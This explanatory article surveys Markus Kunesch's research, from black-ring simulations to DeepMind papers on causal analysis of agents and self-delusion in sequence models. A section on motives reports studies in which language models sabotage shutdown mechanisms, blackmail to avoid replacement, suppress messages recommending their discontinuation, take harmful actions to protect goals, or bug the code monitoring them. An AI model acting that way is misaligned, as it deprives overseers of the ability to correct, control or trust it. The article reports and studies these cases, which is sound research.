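# Markus Kunesch's work on causal analysis of agents, delusions in sequence models and robust policies

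## Who Markus Kunesch is and the ideas his papers build on

Markus Kunesch is a machine-learning researcher who came to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from theoretical physics. In the early 2020s he belonged to a small group around Pedro Ortega that studied artificial agents, which are systems that receive observations and choose actions. The group asked how an outsider can find out why an agent acts as it does, and why a model that predicts well can go wrong once it starts to act. It also asked what an agent is protected against by a training penalty that keeps its behaviour close to a reference. Much of this work relies on the difference between observing an event and causing it.

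### From black holes to artificial agents

Kunesch took a doctorate at Cambridge in numerical relativity, the field that solves Einstein's equations of gravity on large computers. In *End Point of Black Ring Instabilities and the Weak Cosmic Censorship Conjecture* (2015), Figueras, Kunesch and Tunyasuvunakool simulated black rings, which are doughnut-shaped black holes that can exist if space-time has five dimensions. They disturbed each ring slightly. On a thickness scale from 0 to 1, rings of about 0.2 and above collapsed into spherical black holes, while a ring at 0.15 grew bulges connected by ever thinner necks. The team ran out of computing resources before the necks broke, but argued that the necks should pinch off in finite time and leave a naked singularity, a breakdown of space-time with no horizon to hide it. That would violate weak cosmic censorship, the conjecture that such breakdowns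 always stay hidden.

Kunesch's thesis, *Numerical simulations of instabilities in general relativity*, presents this result alongside work on other higher-dimensional black holes and describes GRChombo, the open-source code behind the simulations. By November 2017 Kunesch was at Queen Mary University of London. In a talk at Princeton that month, *Investigating Singularities with Numerical Relativity*, Kunesch (2017) concluded that cosmic censorship, if it holds in our universe, is a special property of four dimensions.

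The next three papers come from DeepMind. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) reports six small experiments on trained agents. Kunesch is seventh of its nine authors, all members of DeepMind's AGI Safety Analysis team. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a model can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. Kunesch is second of its nineteen authors, and the asterisks on the first five names mark members of Safety Analysis, not equal contribution. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) treats the training penalty as a hedge against wrong rewards. Kunesch is fifth of its seven authors.

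Kunesch's later work has moved towards applications. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind evaluation of the company's Gemini models, lists Kunesch among 36 core contributors in alphabetical order. This May 2025 report is also at the top of Kunesch's page in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*Markus Kunesch*), so the public record places Kunesch at Google DeepMind up to that date and shows no move since.

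### What Bayesian theory leaves out

Ortega is an author of all three agent papers and, according to Ortega's web page, used to lead the Safety Analysis team. The papers continue a research programme that Ortega began at Cambridge more than a decade earlier. In the doctoral thesis *A unified framework for resource-bounded autonomous agents interacting with unknown environments*, Ortega identified two problems with the textbook view of a rational agent as a maximiser of expected utility: it requires too much computation to be practical, and it requires the choice of policy to causally precede everything else. Kunesch's papers with Ortega build mainly on the second problem.

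A *policy* is the rule, often probabilistic, by which an agent chooses its actions. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much of it as possible. A *sequence model* predicts the next symbol from the symbols before it, as language models do, and needs no reward. The data it learns from often depend on a *latent variable*, usually written θ, which is a quantity the model does not observe. In recordings of a driver, for example, the driver's destination is a latent variable.

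Bayesian updating is the rule for learning about θ from what one sees. Start with a prior belief $P(\theta)$, observe $x$, and weight each possible value of θ by how well it predicted $x$:

$$P(\theta \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(x \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

This is called *conditioning*. A sequence model that predicts well does something equivalent without being explicitly designed to, because the early part of a sequence carries information about θ, and θ carries information about the rest.

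The formula does not account for where $x$ came from. In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, Ortega (2014) argued that this makes Bayesian theory a theory of a passive subject, who draws inferences from experience but does not shape it. The essay draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, but the mathematics does not depend on his ideas. In an informal companion, *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, Ortega gives the example of a robot with a model of everything that could ever happen to it, including its own movements. If the robot merely conditions on events as they occur, it is like someone watching a film of themselves exploring and picking up stones, who appears in the film but does not cause anything in it.

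### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

Take a barometer whose needle points to either "rain" or "dry". Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the needle agrees with the weather three times in four. Someone who reads "rain" on the dial should raise the probability of rain from 1/2 to 3/4. Someone who pushes the needle to "rain" with a finger should leave it at 1/2. The needle ends up in the same place both times, but only the reading is evidence about the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

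$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{needle}=\text{rain}) = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad P(\text{rain} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{needle}=\text{rain})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The second expression describes an *intervention*. To compute it, one deletes from the model whatever normally sets the needle, sets the needle to the chosen value, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Information can then flow from the needle to its effects but no longer back to its causes. Ortega compares an observation to a filter that removes the histories that do not fit. An action instead changes the process that generates the histories.

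Air pressure moves the needle of a real barometer and also helps cause the weather. A common cause like this, which makes two things vary together though neither causes the other, is a *confounder*. When someone pushes the needle, its position no longer depends on the air pressure, so it can't be used to predict the weather.

Predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what, which a table of frequencies does not show. Ortega's example adds a second, inverted world in which the barometer controls the weather. Both worlds produce the same frequencies of needle and sky, so a robot that gives each world a probability of 1/2 and only watches will stay at 1/2 forever. Suppose the robot instead pushes the needle to "rain" and looks outside. The sky is then dry with probability 1/2 in the ordinary world and 1/4 in the inverted one, so a dry sky raises the robot's belief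 in the ordinary world to 2/3. The dry sky is evidence only because the robot moved the needle itself, though the push alone favours neither world. (Ortega's own worked table forces the weather instead of the needle, but the arithmetic is the same.)

### An agent that ignores its own actions as evidence

Ortega and Daniel Braun, a colleague at Cambridge, had already built agents on this principle. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) considers a designer who has an expert policy for each of several environments but does not know which one the agent will face. The designer wants a single agent that ends up behaving like the right expert. Ortega and Braun score an agent's failure by the KL divergence, also called relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They add up the divergence between the agent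 and the right expert over time, average over the possible environments, and look for the agent that minimizes the result.

If the agent treats everything in its history as an observation, the answer is an ordinary Bayesian mixture. Each environment $m$ gets a weight, which grows when $m$ predicted the actions $a$ and observations $o$ so far:

$$w_m \propto P(m)\prod_{\tau} P(a_\tau \mid m, \text{past})\; P(o_\tau \mid m, \text{past}, a_\tau)$$

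The trouble sits in the first factor of the product. The agent produced those actions itself, by drawing an environment at random according to the weights and doing what that environment's expert would do. An action can only reflect what the agent already believed. Treating past actions as interventions removes the factor:

$$v_m \propto P(m)\prod_{\tau} P(o_\tau \mid m, \text{past}, a_\tau)$$

The action stays to the right of the bar because the probability of an observation depends on what the agent did. Ortega and Braun call the result the *Bayesian control rule*. The agent updates the weights only on observations, draws an environment from them, acts as that environment's expert would, and repeats. This is a form of Thompson sampling, an old heuristic for choosing under uncertainty, but here it follows from a principle.

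Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, tested the effect of the extra factor in a nearly minimal case with two environments and two actions. The expert for environment 1 picks action 1 nine times in ten, and environment 1 produces observation 1 six times in ten. These probabilities are reversed for environment 0. An observation therefore shifts the odds between the environments by a factor of 1.5, but an action wrongly counted as evidence shifts them by a factor of 9. If the naive agent happens to start with the wrong action, it then strongly favors the wrong environment, and its next action will probably be wrong too. When environment 0 was the true one, the naive agent sometimes converged on the right expert and sometimes on the wrong one, at a distance of about 2.65 bits. The agent with the control rule always found the right expert.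 The 2021 report on sequence models calls the naive agent's error self-delusion and credits Ortega's earlier papers with pointing it out first.

The rule does not guarantee success everywhere. Ortega and Braun proved that it converges for a finite set of environments under two conditions, boundedness and consistency. Boundedness requires the evidence against wrong hypotheses to accumulate without varying wildly between runs. Consistency requires hypotheses that agree wherever it matters to lead to the same behaviour. Without it, two hypotheses might agree about one region of the world and differ about another, while their experts both stay in the first region but behave differently there. The agent might then never visit the second region, and so never learn which expert to follow.

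They ran two small but fair tests. The first used a slot machine with ten levers, each paying out with its own unknown probability, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. A common strategy that mostly pulls the best-looking lever and sometimes a random one levelled off at about 60 per cent correct choices. In the long run, the control rule did as well as Gittins indices, a method that plans its exploration in advance. Gittins indices did clearly better early on but needed several hours of computation beforehand, while the control rule needed none. The second test used a 7×7 grid with traps that pay a small reward for going round in circles. The control rule started more slowly than R-learning, a standard algorithm, but reached an average reward of 0.358 per step, against 0.306 for the best of three R-learning settings.

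The early deficit on the slot machine points to a limitation of the rule, which samples from the agent's beliefs and never acts in order to learn. As Ortega and Braun acknowledge, this means it is not the same as optimal behaviour under uncertainty. The rule also assumes that a set of experts is available, and computing an expert policy is often intractable.

A sharper objection is that control engineers have always conditioned on actions without trouble. Ortega and Braun agree, and explain that an engineer's agent chooses its policy by maximising something, which fixes the policy from outside. Conditioning and intervening give the same answer for a quantity fixed from outside. The difference matters when actions are random variables inside the model. That design was slightly unusual in 2009, but it is normal for a sequence model that has learned from recordings of people acting, which is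 why the old argument came back in 2021.

### Helping at a price

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), with Kunesch third of seven authors, applied the method of intervening and observing the result to a question from moral psychology. Someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date does the right thing for the wrong reason, and one way to detect this is to see whether they keep volunteering when the date is elsewhere. The researchers asked whether a test of this kind can work on artificial agents. They proposed two criteria for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another. The more moral agent should keep up morally relevant behaviour as the cost rises, and it should still respond sensibly to cost when nothing moral is at stake. The second criterion rules out agents that are merely inflexible.

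The experiment has a tall agent and a short one in a two-dimensional world of red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick from trees and shrubs and digest all fruit, but it can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit and reach only shrubs, where 70 per cent of its attempts fail. The researchers count it as help when the short agent tries for a yellow fruit and fails, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent eats it. They put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, and vary its width to change how much eating time the tall agent loses by crossing.

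The tall agent's concern for its partner comes from a term in its reward:

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta\,\max(\tilde r_{\text{tall}} - \tilde r_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is a running total of each agent's reward in which older rewards gradually count for less. The tall agent therefore receives a penalty whenever it gets ahead, and β sets the size of that penalty. The researchers trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts up to 15 cells wide. They used a form of meta-learning, in which a system with memory is trained on many variants of a task so that it can adapt to a new one without changing its weights. They then tested the agents on widths up to 20, including some that were not used in training.

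The agents helped less as the desert widened. As expected, the agent with β at 0.75 consistently helped more than the one at 0.5, and the one at 0.25 stopped helping altogether once helping required a sacrifice. Since the researchers set β themselves to control the agents' concern, this result is best read as a check that their test can detect a difference they had built in. Mao and colleagues did not compare helping with a morally neutral behaviour, and without that comparison they decline to conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. They even doubt that the agents would pass, because if the short agent were removed, the tall ones would probably not detect the difference and would carry on as before.

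## Testing why an agent acts by changing its surroundings

An analyst could test the tall agent's reasons by removing the short agent and seeing whether the tall one still drops fruit. Déletang and colleagues had already argued that an analyst cannot learn such reasons just by watching, because watching shows which actions go together with which features of the surroundings, and quite different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The team had often misread its own agents because it lacked a rigorous method.

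The method treats the agent as a black box, so the analyst works only with its inputs and outputs. It relies on a simulator that can stop a run, return to an earlier moment and continue with something changed, such as the position of a reward. The analyst tries such changes to find features that might matter, then reduces the situation to a few variables and builds a causal model of how they influence one another. The model's probabilities come from about 1,000 simulated runs. The analyst then uses software to answer causal questions from the model instead of running more experiments on the agent.

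A question about an agent can concern an association (how often does the agent turn left when the reward is on the left?), an intervention (how often does it turn left if someone puts the reward there?) or a counterfactual (this agent turned left, but would it have done so if the reward had been on the right?).

### The grass and sand maze

The first experiment uses a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. In the two standard mazes, each floor always goes with the same pill position, say grass with a pill on the left and sand with a pill on the right. An agent that reaches the pill in these mazes may be heading for the pill, or it may have learned to turn left on grass and right on sand. The team trained agent A only on the standard mazes and agent B on all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both reach the pill about 99 per cent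 of the time in the standard mazes, so an observer could not tell them apart from any amount of footage recorded there.

Write $T$ for the turn the agent takes, $R$ for the position of the pill and $F$ for the floor. Watching gives the ordinary conditional probability:

$$P(T=\text{left} \mid R=\text{left}) = \sum_f P(T=\text{left} \mid F=f, R=\text{left})\,P(F=f \mid R=\text{left})$$

In the standard mazes a pill on the left always comes with grass, so the sand term has a weight of zero. Someone who moves the pill by hand leaves the floor as it was, and the weights become the plain frequencies of the two floors:

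$$P(T=\text{left} \mid \mathrm{do}(R=\text{left})) = \sum_f P(T=\text{left} \mid F=f, R=\text{left})\,P(F=f)$$

This is the adjustment formula, which differs from the line above only in its last factor. Each floor occurs half the time. An agent that follows the pill turns left on both floors, which gives 1 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 1. An agent that follows the floor turns left on only one, which gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. The measured values were 0.536 for agent A and 0.996 for agent B. Agent A's value implies that it turned left in only about 8 per cent of the runs that had a pill on the left and sand underfoot.

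The formula requires runs in which the floor doesn't match the pill's position in the usual way. The standard mazes never provide any, so the team had to create them. The claim about watching therefore holds only when such runs never occur by chance. If sand sometimes lay under a left-hand pill, an observer who recorded the floor over enough runs could use the same formula without changing the maze. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that observation alone can sometimes reveal part of a causal structure.

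### Memory, generalisation and other hidden differences

The second experiment tests where an agent stores a memory. A cue at the start of a corridor tells the agent which way to turn at the end. One agent remembers the cue internally. The other walks along one side of the corridor or the other depending on the cue, then uses its position to decide which way to turn. Both succeed if they are left undisturbed. When they are pushed to the opposite side on the way, the first agent still turns correctly with probability 0.996, while the second does so with probability 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other.

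In a simpler test of generalisation, the team placed a pill in different parts of a room and compared an agent trained on the whole room with one trained on only part of it. The second agent did well in the part it had trained on, but its success rate fell to 0.230 when the pill was in the north.

For the counterfactual experiment, the team trained one agent to like red pills and another to like green ones. An analyst who doesn't know which agent is in the room sees it take a red pill while the left gate is open, and wants to know whether it would have taken red if the right gate had been open instead. Given the observation, the agent is a red-lover with probability 0.996, and a red-lover takes red about 99.6 per cent of the time. Adding the small chance of a green-lover that errs twice, the probability that it would have taken red is 0.996² + 0.004² ≈ 0.992. The analyst can calculate this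 only by already knowing what kinds of agent there are and how each behaves. The team says that without such a reference population, nobody can make a meaningful counterfactual claim about a single agent.

In the fifth experiment, a blue and a red agent step left or right at the same moment. One leads and the other imitates it, with some random errors. However long an analyst watches, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.500. The analyst can instead force red to the left. Blue then usually goes left too if red is the leader, but only half the time if blue is the leader. The probability that blue leads falls to 0.361 if blue goes left and rises to 0.823 if it goes right. The calculation does not treat the forced move itself as evidence, just as Ortega and Braun's control rule does not treat past actions as evidence. One response from blue is weak evidence, but the test can be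 repeated. By the same arithmetic, if blue copied five forced moves in a row, the probability would fall to about 0.05.

The last experiment puts the reward behind a door that is sometimes closed, with a key elsewhere in the room. The team trained agent A with open and closed doors and agent B only with closed ones. Both collect the reward nearly every time. Agent B takes the key whether or not it needs it. Agent A took the key in 99.8 per cent of runs with a closed door and 51.3 per cent of runs with an open one. This conflicts with the statement in the text that agent A appears to take the key only when the door is closed.

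To find how far the door affects the reward by way of the key, the team chained two effects together, with $D$ for the door, $K$ for taking the key and $R$ now for getting the reward:

$$f(D=d) = \sum_k P(K=k \mid \mathrm{do}(D=d))\,P(R=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(K=k))$$

For agent A this gives 0.978 with the door closed and 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744 with it open, a difference of 0.234. For agent B the difference is 0.001. The contrast is real, since only agent A's choice to take the key depends on the door. But the 0.234 is not an actual loss of reward, because agent A collected the reward in 99.5 per cent of runs with an open door. The discrepancy arises because 0.497 is the success rate without a key averaged over open and closed doors, while going without the key barely lowers the success rate when the door is open.

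### What the analyst has to bring

These were easy cases, because the team had usually trained the two agents to differ and anyone who looks at the maze can see the grass. Déletang and colleagues do not expect confounders to be so visible in general. They describe finding good hypotheses and experiments as very labour-intensive, and they did not know how to scale it up, for instance by automating it. If nobody had thought of the floor as a possible cue, moving the pill would have shown that agent A was not following the pill, but not what it was following.

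The team also published its estimates without confidence intervals. This hardly matters in the maze, where even a margin of error of several percentage points is small compared with the 46-point gap between the agents. It matters much more for rare failures, because an agent that never fails in 1,000 runs may still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. An analyst who assumes the true rate is zero will underestimate the danger.

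The team argues that the method produces explanations people can understand, because people propose them. The explanation "it follows the floor" refers to the floor rather than to the activity of neurons, and the analyst can choose how much detail to include. Anyone who doubts the explanation can test it by changing the floor. This seems a fair reply to the complaint that the method ignores the agent's internals, at least when the aim is to predict what the agent will do. The method does not help the analyst find a hypothesis to test.

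Déletang and colleagues describe the released code as an "Agent Debugger". It supports only a two-dimensional grid world, but they expected the method to work on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, because it also takes inputs and produces outputs. They thought the harder part might be choosing the right variables and interventions.

### Looking for a language model's motive

Knowing why an agent acted has since become important in practice. *Why did my model do that?* describes a hypothetical case in which a company's coding agent puts a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or confused, and each possibility needs a different fix. *Model Incrimination* makes the same point and offers six simulated environments in which investigators can practise telling such causes apart.

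Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, applied the logic of the maze on a large scale at the UK AI Security Institute. They built 11 simulated situations in which a language model could do something its operators would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features independently and at random. Six were strategic, meaning they changed what the model stood to gain or lose, for example through a threat of replacement. The other six included the calendar date and instructions to consult humans. Across 23 models and 628,653 samples, the two groups of features explained the behaviour about equally well. The strategic features with the largest effects were a stated goal and a conflict between the model's goal and the humans'. Where these two had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92 per cent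 of the time.

UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, explains how such results bear on motive. If clearer instructions stop the behaviour, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for it. If a conflict of goals makes the behaviour more frequent, misalignment becomes more likely. One of the study's environments shows how the second inference can go wrong. A user asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the researchers count a failure to send it as misconduct. Recent Claude models almost never failed to send it when there was no conflict of goals, but failed far more often when there was one. The transcripts show that they were often asking the user for clarification first, so although the conflict caused the change, the models' reason may well have been caution.

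Another of the 12 features bears more directly on whether a model is pursuing a goal at all. Google DeepMind (2022) defined agents as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions on the world change. Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether the misconduct would achieve anything and found that it made little difference. They take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. This evidence is weak because the cue was subtler than the others and the researchers did not measure whether the models believed it. They had also tuned their environments until misconduct appeared, and some models remarked that they were being tested, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

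Ambiguous instructions do not fully explain why models resist shutdown either. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 models a simple task that a shutdown mechanism could interrupt. Some models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The wording and placement of the instruction affected how often models obeyed it. Oddly, they obeyed it less when it was in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation, than when it came from the user. This sensitivity makes it hard to attribute the sabotage to a fixed drive to survive.

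Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied the stakes instead. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and used the answers to give each goal and harm a score. They then made the model choose between losing a goal and doing a harm. Adding the two scores explained over half of the variation in held-out choices, which suggests that the model was trading off the goal against the harm. When the model had to discover the conflict by reading through a mailbox, it did harm less often, mostly because it never reached a decision rather than because it refused. A low rate of harm is therefore poor evidence that a model will refuse to do harm.

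Models that reason in writing allow a similar experiment to rewinding a simulator and branching from an earlier point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. They cut a sentence from the model's reasoning and let the model continue from that point 100 times. Cutting sentences about the model's own survival, along with any later repetition of the idea, hardly changed what it did, with a KL divergence between the outcomes of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is mostly justification after the fact. Self-preservation could still be a motive, since a motive can affect what a model does without being written down. In another of their experiments, hints that a model never mentioned still influenced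 its answers to multiple-choice questions.

Counterfactual questions about language model agents also need some care, because these agents act through text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes asking about the meaning of an action rather than its exact text. If an agent picked option 2 because it was the cautious choice, we should expect it to pick the cautious option in a different situation, even if that is no longer option 2.

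The labour that worried the 2021 team can now be automated at low cost. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system in which one AI model spots an unexpected response by another, guesses the cause and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt. An investigation costs about $1 to $2. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had relied on the names rather than the arithmetic, much as agent A relied on the floor.

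Karvonen and colleagues think many of the automated explanations are partly wrong or miss an important cause, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict those effects. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly named the feature as the cause in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit had changed the behaviour.

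## When a model takes its own actions as evidence

When a sequence model trained to predict an expert is allowed to act, it can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about itself. An analyst who pushed an agent to the left would make the same mistake by treating the move as a clue about the agent. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*, or auto-suggestive delusion, and explain it with a game of two boxes.

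### The prize and the frog

One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of many such games, which show the box $a$ the expert opened and what was inside, but not the arrangement θ. The model predicts the expert as well as possible. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty, because no record contains a frog.

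Now the model plays by itself. It picks a box at random, since that is what its predictions recommend, and the pick becomes part of its history. Conditioning on this history gives

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1$$

The model is certain of the prize whichever box it picked. But a random pick carries no information about where the prize is, so the beliefs about θ should stay as they were:

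$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The arrangement is a confounder, because in the records it determined both which box the expert opened and what the expert found. The correction requires knowing this causal order. If opening a box caused the prize to be in it, certainty would be correct even after a random pick. If the model were given the arrangement before choosing, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer.

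The box model's error appears only when the model acts. Models also make false statements because their training data were wrong or because they never learned a fact, but the box model has neither problem. It also doesn't rely on a misleading cue, unlike the maze agent, which followed the floor instead of the pill. Ortega and colleagues treat that kind of confounding, which lies in what the agent observes, as a separate problem.

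They also separate self-delusion from distribution shift, where a model performs badly in situations that were rare in training. A better model or more data can help with distribution shift, but neither can remove the bias in the box game. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, disagree and treat the failure as covariate shift, a change in which situations come up while the right response to each stays the same. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a situation. If it includes θ, the expert's response never changes and Swamy and colleagues are right. But the model has only the history, and the same history means different things depending on who produced it. The separation seems more useful for deciding how to fix the problem, since more records of the same kind would not fix it.

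### Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it

To imitate the expert without deluding itself, a model should draw its next action from

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) = \sum_\theta P(a_{t+1} \mid \theta, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t})\,P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})$$

Here $a_{1:t}$ are the agent's past actions and $o_{1:t}$ its past observations. The formula is a weighted average of what the expert would do under each hypothesis about θ, and only the observations change the weights. With many hypotheses the sum may be too large to compute, but the agent can sample an action by Thompson sampling, as under Ortega and Braun's control rule. It picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. The agent explores because it sometimes picks a hypothesis it considers unlikely, and the result of acting on it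 gives the agent new evidence.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a slot machine with five arms. One arm is best and pays with probability 0.75, while the others pay with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best arm but is a little careless, and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.20 in every arm pulls one and gets nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, its belief that this arm is the best becomes

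$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.03}{0.09} \approx 0.33$$

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 disappear:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.2 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.05}{0.65} \approx 0.08$$

So the first agent becomes more confident in an arm after pulling it and getting no reward. The pull multiplies the odds of this arm against any other by 6, and the missing reward divides them by only 3. After ten pulls of the same arm without a reward, the agent's belief in it would be above 0.99.

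The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With conditioning, the agent fixed on a wrong arm almost immediately in one run, spent most of its pulls on a different wrong arm in another, and settled on the best arm in the third. With intervention, the agents switched arms more at first, but all three were mostly pulling the best arm by the end. These six short runs illustrate the argument but aren't enough to estimate how often the delusion occurs.

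Swamy and colleagues ran a much fuller test of the same two ways of updating beliefs, with five arms and 100 trials of 2,000 steps at each setting. They varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is wrong. The agent that intervenes matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The agent that conditions matched the expert in some settings, but in others it kept repeating its first random choice and was right in only one case in five. A small change in either error rate could move it from success to failure. The arithmetic above suggests why. If the feedback were right 95 per cent of the time, one bad result would divide the odds by 19, which more than cancels the factor of 6. An expert who errs more often also helps, because each pull is then weaker evidence.

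### Teaching with actions that never happen

All of this assumes that someone has written down θ and its effects. For a model that has to learn from data, Ortega and colleagues propose a form of meta-learning in which the expert knows θ and the agent does not. When an observation is due, the agent predicts it and incurs a loss of $-\log P(o)$, where $o$ is the actual observation. They call this *factual teaching*. When an action is due, the agent predicts what the expert would do, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals the action they would have taken at that point, $\bar a$, and the agent incurs a loss of $-\log P(\bar a)$. This is *counterfactual teaching*, because the expert's action never takes place and only the agent's own action enters the history.

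The scheme works because the agent's actions during training depend only on what it has already seen, so they contain no further information about θ. The predictor with the lowest average penalty therefore does not treat them as evidence, and the paper proves that this predictor follows the acting rule given above. The scheme resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations a learner reaches, although DAgger was designed to address distribution shift.

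The scheme is demanding because the model must treat the same symbol differently depending on whether it came from outside or from the model itself. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories of three binary symbols, but 4³ = 64 if each symbol may come from either source. A chatbot would have to learn every word both as input and as its own output.

Recordings can't replace the live expert. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 1, but the agent picks box 2 in training. The recording doesn't show what would have happened after that choice. One could continue with another recording that starts with box 2, but the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. Even a dataset that contains every possible sequence has this problem, so Ortega and colleagues conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the hidden variable. They leave open how to build these assumptions into meta-learning.

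Another theoretical paper, *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), proves that if the hidden variable does not affect how the surroundings change, expert recordings are useless for imitation without further information about the variable or the reward. If the reward does not depend on the hidden variable, imitation becomes possible. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) assumes the variable stays fixed throughout each recording, so a learner may be able to infer it from past events.

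Swamy and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot to imitate an expert that knew the target speed, while the robot saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the robot access to the last five steps, which should have helped it work out the target, made it perform worse when it was trained on recordings, but not when it was trained with DAgger.

Ortega and colleagues concede that this problem matters little when the observations reveal the hidden variable. If the boxes were glass, the model would see the prize, and its choice would add no information. They expect many practical tasks to be like this.

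### Language models reading their own words

A language model learns to infer things about a text's writer, such as what they know and intend. These inferences go wrong when the model wrote part of the text itself. If a user writes the first and third words and the model writes the second, the right prediction of the fourth is $P(x_4 \mid x_1, \mathrm{do}(x_2), x_3)$, but an ordinary language model computes $P(x_4 \mid x_1, x_2, x_3)$.

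The 2021 paper does not test this on a language model. It opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has said that there are only tacos. The example is awkward because a flat correction is strong evidence, so the delusion should be weak. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a better example. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". It then has to continue a text that names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such texts usually know who the author is.

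Douglas and colleagues measured the effect in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned from experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new one each time, which only the experts knew. When the model played, it set the last five switches more or less at random and then predicted success. The researchers measured this delusion as the KL divergence between the predicted and true chances that the lock was open. It fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after they trained the model further on its own games, with failures labelled as such. The experts' records had lacked failures, so the new games corrected the model's expectations, but its rate of correct solutions rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

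Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, should reduce self-delusion in the same way. Esanu, in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, argues that it leaves the confounding in place and reduces only exposure bias, the build-up of errors in a model that learned from correct text but has to continue its own. The mathematics of counterfactual teaching supports Douglas and colleagues in principle, because the key condition is that the model trains on histories containing its own actions. But the feedback also has to depend on the truth, and a rater who can't tell whether Maxwell wrote the paper will not correct the model's guess.

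The closest test on real language models is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025). They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again while either showing or masking its first answer. When they added no other information, the model's average overconfidence was 0.001 with the answer masked and 0.210 with it visible, and the model never changed a visible answer. Plain copying does not explain this, because on a trivial task the model changed 74.5 per cent of the wrong answers that the researchers displayed as its own, but only 8.8 per cent of its real ones.

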